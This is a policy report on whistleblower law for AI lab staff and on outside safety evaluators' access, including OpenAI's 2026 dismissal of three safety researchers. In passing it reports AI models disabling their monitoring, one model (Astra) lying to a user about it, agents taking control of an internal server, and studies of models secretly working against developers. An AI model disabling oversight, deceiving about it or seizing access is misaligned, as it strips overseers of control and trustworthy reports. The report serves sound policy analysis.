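| SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical-incident risk | Substantial danger from catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | Attorney General; federal authorities; managers; covered colleagues who can investigate | Fast court orders, legal fees |
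| Sarbanes-Oxley 806 | Employees of listed companies and their contractors | Suspected shareholder fraud and related offences | Federal agencies; Congress; managers; colleagues who can investigate | Reinstatement, back pay, legal fees |
| Dodd-Frank | People who have reported to the SEC | Suspected securities violations | SEC | Reinstatement, double back pay, legal fees; possible award |
| EU Directive | Almost anyone with a work connection | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU law | The company; authorities; the public, on conditions | Set by national law; employer must disprove retaliation |
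| UK Employment Rights Act | Employees and many other workers | Crimes, breaches of duty, dangers to health and safety, and other listed wrongs | Employer; lawyer; listed bodies; the public, on conditions | Uncapped compensation, interim pay |

### Where American protection runs out

#### Dangers that break no law

LawAI imagines a lab whose tests show that a model gives extremely effective help with making a biological weapon if the user makes a little effort to get around its safeguards. The lab releases the model anyway. An employee who told the government would have no protection under section 1102.5 unless the release broke a law.

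SB 53 has narrowed this gap in two ways. A member of the safety team could now report the danger directly, since biological weapons are on the list. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so section 1102.5 protects any employee in California who reports that a developer has ignored its framework. How much an ordinary engineer may safely report therefore depends partly on how specific the promises in the company's framework are.

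Other states have simpler rules. LawAI notes that Illinois protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. New York's general whistleblower law also covers such dangers, although employees there must usually try to tell their employer before going to the authorities. An engineer in New York may therefore be better protected than a colleague doing the same job in San Francisco.

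#### Staff outside the safety team

The people who first notice a problem often don't work on safety. When OpenAI's agents took control of an internal server in July 2026, for example, staff found out because the server crashed. An engineer who keeps servers running may not be "responsible for" the risk of critical safety incidents. A product manager who sees a chart that contradicts the system card probably isn't either.

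The narrow definition may be justified because safety staff are better able to judge whether a strange event is dangerous, and because it limits how many people can claim protection after revealing a company's secrets. But SB 53 allows these reports to go only to officials and people inside the company, who can check them and keep them confidential. An unnecessary report would do little harm compared with the harm that could follow if a frightened engineer stayed silent.

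Even members of the safety team can't be certain that SB 53 protects them when they report a danger as part of their job. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out that employers can argue that such employees were "merely doing their job" and are not whistleblowers. Section 1102.5 rules out that argument, but SB 53 does not expressly do so. A court would probably still reject it, because everyone SB 53 protects has a job that involves assessing, managing or addressing danger, and accepting the argument would leave the law protecting hardly anyone.

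#### The press

The EU Directive lets a whistleblower go public, for example to a newspaper, if they have reported to the authorities and seen no appropriate action within the deadline, normally three months. They can go public at once if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the public is in imminent danger, or that officials are unlikely to deal with the breach because, for example, someone may destroy the evidence. British law has similar conditions, but also requires that the disclosure be reasonable in the circumstances and normally that the worker not make it for personal gain, so someone who sells the story may lose protection.

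American law mostly protects reports to the authorities, not disclosures to the public. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the Ninth Circuit held that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect two auditors whom Boeing had fired for telling a Seattle newspaper about weaknesses in the company's financial controls. The court reasoned that the act lists who may receive a report, and the press is not on the list. Ganz and Koch call legal protection for public disclosure "unprecedented in the US" and so do not recommend it to American legislators. Their description is roughly right for private companies, but federal employees have had more freedom. In 2015 the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter about cuts to security on flights.

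The European conditions seem a fair compromise, because they give officials the first chance to act but don't let them suppress a report. Three months may be too long to wait when a lab can train and release a model in that time, but the exception for imminent danger covers the worst cases.

### What Anthropic's listing changed for its staff

Sarbanes-Oxley began to cover Anthropic's employees when the company listed its shares in November 2026. Before then, federal securities law protected an employee who told the SEC that the company was misleading investors, but generally not one who told only a manager. It now protects both, as well as employees who take their concerns to a member of Congress. The company also cannot rely on an earlier agreement to send Sarbanes-Oxley disputes to private arbitration.

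The change matters less to employees in California than to those in states with weaker rules, because California's section 1102.5 already protected employees who told a manager about a suspected violation of any law, including securities law. Courts have generally been reluctant to apply section 806 to people who work abroad, so employees in the London office may gain little.

Anthropic's listing also increased the number of safety problems that might amount to securities violations. An employee might now reasonably suspect a breach of SEC rules if Anthropic's safeguards had repeatedly failed but one of its regular reports described such failures as only a possibility. OpenAI has not listed its shares, so the same failures there would support a securities complaint only if OpenAI had misled the people it raised money from.

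Securities law does not cover an employee's warning that Anthropic is taking too much risk if the company has been honest about that risk. Anthropic told investors at length that its technology might be catastrophic, which makes it harder for an employee to argue that the company concealed the danger.

### The channels for a report

#### Inside the company

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. Employees can use it to report the same dangers and violations that the protection from retaliation covers, but they need only a good-faith belief. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. It must also share the reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director accused in the report.

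The quarterly rule is valuable because it stops middle managers from suppressing a complaint. Anonymity is harder to guarantee, because if a report quotes a log that only five people had access to, the employer can narrow the possible sources to those five.

Some companies offer more than SB 53 requires. OpenAI set up an anonymous integrity hotline in 2024, and Anthropic has a channel through which all staff can report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, whether or not the breach creates a danger. Koch's organisation, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, campaigns for all labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, as OpenAI has done. Publication would let outsiders check whether a company's channel is independent of the executives employees might report. Ganz and Koch recommend that the board run the channel, not managers or the legal team.

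#### Outside the company

Covered employees in California can use the state Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The AI Office opened its own reporting tool in November 2025. It is an encrypted website where people can anonymously report suspected breaches of the AI Act, then use a secure inbox to answer officials' questions and learn what happened to the report. For its first eight months, the tool offered confidentiality but no specific protection from retaliation for reporting breaches of the Act. Ganz and Koch, who advised the AI Office on the tool, describe it as the world's first whistleblowing channel specialised in AI.

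Only the SEC pays whistleblowers; California and the EU pay nothing for a report that a model is dangerous. If a whistleblower's information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC must normally award the whistleblower between 10% and 30% of the money collected. A $50 million penalty could bring an award of $5 million to $15 million. An award that large might compensate a researcher for a ruined career, but the prospect of one also encourages employees to describe a safety problem as a problem for investors. Whistleblowers can also report to the SEC anonymously if they use a lawyer.

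#### Whether staff trust the channels

Ganz and Koch cite research finding that whistleblowers in other industries reveal about 40% of fraud, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. These figures are poor evidence about AI labs because fraud leaves financial records and breaks well-known laws, while an employee worried about a model may not be sure that anything is wrong.

Ganz and Koch believe that employees stay silent mainly because they expect nobody to act on a report, though they cite no survey of lab staff. If they are right, deadlines for replying may matter as much as protection from dismissal. The EU requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and normally to give feedback within three months. SB 53 requires the company to provide monthly updates but sets no deadline for the Attorney General to reply. Some lab employees discuss risks in encrypted chats, which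 suggests some distrust of official channels but does not show how common it is.

### Why retaliation is hard to prove

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive. Sayidali and colleagues write that in the weeks before, she had objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and that she was dismissed for sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies the accusation.

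An outsider cannot tell from these facts who is right. A company that wanted to punish a critic would look for another reason to dismiss her, but a company could also happen to find a genuine reason soon after she criticised a product. OpenAI holds most of the best evidence, which would be internal messages about the decision, the details of the complaint against her, and how the company had treated other people facing similar accusations.

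She would also have to show that her objections were legally protected. An executive who opposes a launch because she thinks it unwise has not necessarily reported a violation of law. SB 53 would probably not protect her objections, because harm to children from a consumer product is not normally a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

If the objections did qualify, California's rules would favour her. Since 2024, if an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a disclosure that section 1102.5 protects, courts presume retaliation unless the employer rebuts the presumption. Otherwise, the employee has to show only that the disclosure was a "contributing factor" in the decision. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual in civil cases, that it would have made the same decision for legitimate reasons. If OpenAI could prove that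 it would have dismissed her over the discrimination complaint anyway, she would get nothing. Work Lawyers cites a 2025 decision in which a California appeals court refused even legal fees to an employee in that position.

#### *Murray v. UBS*

Even a claim that convinces a jury can fail years later. Trevor Murray, a strategist at the bank UBS, complained that colleagues were pressing him to skew his research on mortgage securities. UBS fired him in 2012, about two months after he complained, by his account (Claims Journal, *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower's Jury Award*, 2025). UBS said he lost his job in a cost-cutting campaign that eliminated thousands of others. A jury believed Murray and awarded him about $900,000 (Public Citizen, *Murray v. UBS Securities*).

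The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, overturned the verdict because the jury had not been asked whether UBS intended to retaliate. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in 2024. Employees suing under Sarbanes-Oxley must prove that their report contributed to their dismissal, but they do not have to prove that their employer intended to retaliate.

This was an important victory for whistleblowers, but Murray did not keep his award. The trial judge had told the jury that a contributing factor is anything that "tended to affect" the decision in any way. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2025), the Second Circuit majority held that jurors might have misunderstood this and found for Murray because whistleblowing tends to get people fired, without deciding whether it helped to get him fired. ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court declines to revive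 UBS retaliation lawsuit* (2025) reports Murray's reply that at least ten other federal appeals courts use the broader wording, and that the new rule would make it harder to rely on evidence such as close timing. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case again in November 2025, 13 years after he lost his job.

The Second Circuit's distinction is reasonable in principle, but an employee rarely has direct proof of why a manager made a decision. California courts do not have to follow the distinction when they interpret state law. Still, a lab employee deciding whether to speak has good reason to worry about spending ten years in court.

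Pay and immigration status add to the pressure. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Most whistleblower laws do not say whether lost equity counts as lost pay, though courts have sometimes compensated employees for it. Foreign employees who lose their jobs may also lose the right to stay in the country and have to pursue their cases from abroad.

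### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a bill to fill the largest federal gap. Two more Republicans and three Democrats joined him. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover current and former employees and contractors of any business, whatever their role. They could report:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
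- a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI technology;
- a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" from AI to public safety, public health or national security.

An employee could report to a regulator, law enforcement, any member of Congress, or a person inside the company with the power to act. Someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department and could sue in federal court if the department did not decide within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay and legal fees. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration.

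The bill went to the Senate's health and labour committee. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support of it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described it as still pending on 5 November. If it does not pass by early January, it will expire with the current Congress.

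#### Objections and replies

Whistleblower protection has attracted less opposition than most AI legislation. LawAI notes that even some prominent opponents of California's vetoed SB 1047 approved of an early version of SB 53. Employers could still raise reasonable objections to this bill.

One objection is that nobody can be sure what an "appropriate" response to danger is. An engineer who loses an argument about a release could call the company's decision a failure to respond and then claim protection from dismissal. But the employee's belief must be reasonable, and the company can still dismiss the engineer for poor work or other reasons unrelated to the report. Similar language, "substantial and specific danger," already appears in the federal law that protects government employees.

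Another concern is that a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring its staff. Grassley's bill largely avoids this because it does not protect disclosures to competitors or the public. But the bill may protect trade secrets too much, because it covers only a "lawful act" by the employee, and the existing federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers only reports of suspected violations of law. A company might argue that an employee acted unlawfully by giving secret test results to an agency if the danger they showed broke no law. Congress could remove the doubt by extending the immunity to every report that the bill protects.

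The bill also defines AI very broadly, to include almost any software that learns from data, so a covered employer could be a small shop that uses such software to forecast sales. This breadth matters little because the bill mainly forbids businesses to punish people for reporting serious dangers, rather than requiring them to file reports or buy equipment.

Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to go further. The bill omits several of Ganz and Koch's recommendations. It does not mention equity or visas, create a presumption of retaliation or fine companies that retaliate. It also does not set up an office with the expertise to assess reports about AI. An employee could safely tell a federal agency about a dangerous model, but the agency might have no power to act.

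Proving retaliation would also remain difficult. The bill uses the same burdens of proof as Sarbanes-Oxley, so the dispute over what counts as a contributing factor would carry over to AI cases.

### The example finding

Suppose two employees in California know that an internal model switched off its monitor. One is a safety researcher who assesses the risk of such events, and the other is an engineer who maintains the servers and found the log by chance.

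If the company promised in its framework to keep the monitor running, both can report a suspected violation of SB 53. The engineer does not need to be an expert, because a large developer's framework is public and anyone can compare it with the log.

Their positions differ if the company broke no promise. The researcher could rely on SB 53, but would need reasonable cause to connect the event to a catastrophic risk. One harmless shutdown might not be enough. Evidence that the model had hidden what it did, or that managers knew and gave it wider access anyway, would make the case much stronger. The engineer could have the same evidence but no protection under either California law.

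Grassley's bill would treat the two equally, since it protects everyone who works for the company. They would still have to show that the company had failed to respond properly to a substantial danger, which would be difficult if managers had fixed the monitor within an hour and investigated the cause.

| What the employee does in California | Safety researcher | Server engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the Attorney General that the company broke its published framework | Protected by SB 53 and section 1102.5 | Protected by section 1102.5 |
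| Tells the Attorney General about a danger that breaks no law | Protected by SB 53 if the link to catastrophic risk is reasonable | Probably not protected |
| Tells a manager at a listed company that it misled investors about the monitor | Protected by Sarbanes-Oxley and section 1102.5 | Same |
| Tells the SEC that a private company misled investors about the monitor | Protected by Dodd-Frank and section 1102.5 | Same |
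| Tells a newspaper | Probably not protected | Probably not protected |

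## When staff share information with outside safety evaluators

Some employees talk to outside evaluators as part of their job, and during these conversations they may not know exactly where authorised disclosure ends and independent disclosure begins. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 was partly about that boundary.

### What an evaluator agrees to

Outside evaluators usually get access under a contract. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from some of the company's agreements. Evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements and need OpenAI's written approval before they publish. Confidential information includes unreleased models, their outputs, any work the evaluator produces with them and the terms of the contract. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and never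 makes payment depend on the results.

Under such terms, an evaluator who found a dangerous ability in an unreleased model could not publish the finding without the company's consent. One excerpt allows disclosures that the law requires, but SB 53 requires reports from developers, not evaluators, so this exception would not help an evaluator who wanted to warn California.

Later agreements have varied. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI accompanied them on site and gave them devices that never left the building, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently tell readers what it had redacted.

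METR had more freedom when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and it lists the important evidence they could and could not discuss. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. Unless evaluators can disclose redactions, readers can't distinguish an evaluator who saw little from one who saw a great deal and had to leave it out.

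### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman called giving evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea and pledged to do the same. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

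Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture (a model's internal design). Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings. Its other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report, needs the company's approval to publish.

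OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the company's own tests of whether its models behave as intended.
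- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers improve safety.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes it falls well short of Altman's pledge. He notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, and that OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that its six weeks of access are "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

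The table compares the terms that matter most to staff. Its sources are the accounts above, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others | Researchers OpenAI makes available to provide context |
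| Limits on access | No customer data, privileged material or model architecture | Selected models and records; no internal Slack messages | Selected models and tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Limits on publication | Defined redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | Redactions; nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | Redactions; no results about internal-only models |

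If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

The fullest account of the dismissals is a Wall Street Journal report from late October, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Before joining OpenAI, two of the three researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had led a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve people's ability to read a model's chain of thought. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a co-author.

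In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that would hide more of a model's reasoning. Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal by August. Balesni says he removed company secrets from it and shared it with Greenblatt after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help, and Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. People at OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. The company says Mia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing its intellectual property. Korbak says he warned that METR would get too little access.

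On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but made less of its thinking visible. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused". Within weeks the company began investigating the leak, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with an outside researcher to disappear. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker.

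OpenAI dismissed all three about a week later, on 1 October, in simultaneous meetings. The researchers say it gave them different reasons:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him it was because of how he communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express (2026).
- Balesni says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.
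- Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, then opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once.

OpenAI says it had no problem with Wang's access itself, which leaves it unclear what she did wrong in the company's view.

The three published a letter on 8 October to board members and several of OpenAI's safety and advisory bodies. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reported that they denied being The Information's source and said they had coordinated their outside communications with board members and senior executives. They feared that the dismissals would frighten colleagues, and urged OpenAI not to use the firings as a pretext for abandoning outside evaluators. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety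 researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that Balesni said in a separate post that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety before the company's near-term interests.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that the researchers had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their letter. It also said the dismissals were "not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It later told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

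#### What remains undisclosed

OpenAI has not publicly identified the information it says the researchers mishandled or the rule it says they broke. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that the company also alleged a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details. The researchers do not appear to have published the messages or the permission Balesni describes.

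The disappearing messages prove little, because someone hiding a leak would choose that setting, but so would someone following what Korbak calls "basic security best practice". The setting may also have deleted evidence that could clear the former employees. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, but that is a weak reason for silence when the former employees themselves complain that they never received a written explanation. OpenAI could at least describe the kind of information involved without revealing the secret.

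#### What followed

The dismissals drew the attention of lawmakers, including the 20 House Democrats who urged OpenAI in late October to protect whistleblowers. California's November lawsuit focused on the company's loss of control over its agents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

OpenAI went ahead with its evaluator partnerships, which counts against the fear that it would use the dismissals to end them. However, according to Mowshowitz, all three researchers regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Korbak says former colleagues tell him they are now afraid to talk to outside organisations. He is not a neutral witness, but a rule that lets only pre-approved staff speak freely would discourage the others anyway.

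### Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

OpenAI had dismissed researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling future AI systems, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning. Woo and Palazzolo, who broke the story in The Information, wrote that it was unclear what the two had leaked.

Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June that he had sent three outside researchers a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures that advanced AI would need, after removing anything he considered sensitive. He said that when he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He also said OpenAI had told him that it dismissed him, rather than just warning him, because he had sent board members a memo criticising its security. OpenAI denied that the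 concerns he raised had led to his departure.

Aschenbrenner says he was seeking feedback on his own ideas, whereas Korbak's job in 2026 was to help METR investigate. But Aschenbrenner and Balesni both describe removing the sensitive parts of a document before sharing it. Employees who do this must judge for themselves what the company considers sensitive, and the company can disagree afterwards.

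### Whether the law would protect such a disclosure

Most American whistleblower laws would probably not protect an OpenAI researcher who gave METR solid evidence, beyond what the company had agreed to share, that OpenAI was breaking its own safety framework. These laws mainly protect reports to officials or within the company, and METR is a private nonprofit. Its researchers are not OpenAI employees, even when they have employee-like access.

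The answer would change if the researcher took the same evidence to California's Attorney General. It might also change if the researcher had already warned managers and could show that the company was punishing that warning. Korbak says he warned OpenAI for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, and he believes it dismissed him for those warnings. In court, the warnings might help him more than his conversations with METR. He would still have to show that the law protected them, and OpenAI could argue that it would have dismissed him anyway for mishandling information.

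Employees of a listed company such as Anthropic might also rely on Sarbanes-Oxley, whose listed recipients include a "person working for the employer" who has authority to investigate misconduct. An embedded evaluator might fit that description, but arguing that METR works for Anthropic would be hard to reconcile with METR's claim to be independent.

European law is clearer about outside recipients. In Britain, a disclosure to an outsider counts as a disclosure to the employer if the worker uses a procedure the employer has authorised. The EU's Whistleblower Directive lets a company hire an outside organisation to run its internal reporting channel. A lab could use either rule to protect staff who report to an evaluator, but an unapproved Signal chat would not count as an internal report under either.

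### The case for a single approved channel

OpenAI argues that it cannot do its work "without a high degree of trust". If every employee decides separately what to tell outsiders, a company may be unable to trace a leak or prevent the next one. Reuters reported that AI labs also worry that evaluators could take secrets to rivals. The threat of espionage is real. Shortly before news of the Signal chats, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026).

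Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for using public models and in May probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An approved channel on company devices also leaves a record, which can protect an honest employee from a false accusation.

Critics answer that an evaluator who hears only approved facts is not independent. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". An evaluator can't ask for a log without knowing it exists, and the person who knows may be an engineer the developer didn't think to approve. Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026), who work with AI whistleblowers, argue in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that a developer under voluntary oversight shares only what it wants and hides the rest.

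The security argument justifies controlling how information is shared and withholding a few kinds of secrets, but not choosing which employees may speak. An unapproved engineer talking to an evaluator in a secure room at OpenAI need not reveal more to rivals than an approved one would. Anthropic has valuable secrets too, and lets its staff talk to METR much more freely, but that arrangement is too new to show whether it will prevent leaks.

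The argument for making Apollo verify what employees tell it before publishing is stronger, because staff can be mistaken. But Apollo could publish an unverified claim and label it as unconfirmed. Under the current rule, OpenAI can keep an employee's account out of the report whenever Apollo lacks other evidence for it.

### How to settle the boundary in advance

#### Written scopes

Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. Anthropic lists what staff must not share and encourages them to share the rest, which is easier to follow than a list of approved people and topics. Whether a new design hides a model's reasoning is still a hard case, because it is important for safety but is also a fact about model architecture, which Anthropic tells staff not to share. Employees would need someone who can quickly give them a written answer in such cases.

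METR's own proposals, made on 14 October, would have developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and would let evaluators disclose limits on their access.

#### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who meet certain conditions. A company could promise not to discipline an employee who in good faith tells an approved evaluator more than the rules allow, as long as the information stays on secure systems and includes no model weights or similar secrets. This promise would be more dependable in employment contracts than in a policy the company can change.

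Legislators could also add evaluators to the list of people employees may safely report to. They would have to limit this to licensed organisations so that a rival could not set itself up as an evaluator to collect secrets. The auditors in Illinois's law and the verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act would be natural candidates.

#### A direct line to the regulator

Transluce can take disagreements to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and will give the committee its unredacted findings. This bypasses the managers whose work Transluce is reviewing, but the information stays within OpenAI's governance.

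Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks. Those examiners are government officials with a legal right to see a bank's records, and federal law protects bank employees who report violations to them. METR, by contrast, has access only because Anthropic agreed to it.

Financial auditors are a closer model, since the company they audit hires them. Under US securities law, if an auditor of a listed company finds a serious illegal act that management fails to correct, it must report this to the board. The company then has one business day to tell the SEC, and if it doesn't, the auditor must. A similar rule for AI would have to list the dangerous findings that evaluators must report, because many of them involve no illegal act. The evaluations would also have to be compulsory, since a developer free to refuse evaluators might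 stop inviting them.

### The example finding

Suppose an engineer tells an embedded evaluator that an internal model switched off its monitor. At Anthropic, this would probably be an authorised disclosure, because the evaluator, METR, is there to assess risks and incidents, and the company encourages staff to share information with it. METR could then publish the finding, subject to redactions.

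At OpenAI the event would fall within Apollo's project, which includes checking whether models have tried to subvert their developers during internal use. OpenAI has disclosed two cases in which models disabled monitoring, and The Hans India reported that in one of them Astra lied to the user about it. If the engineer were not on the approved list, Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before discussing the event in any depth. Apollo could publish the engineer's account only if OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo established the facts independently, for instance from a log.

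Sending that log to the same evaluator on Signal without permission would be an independent disclosure, and American law would probably not protect the engineer from being fired for it.
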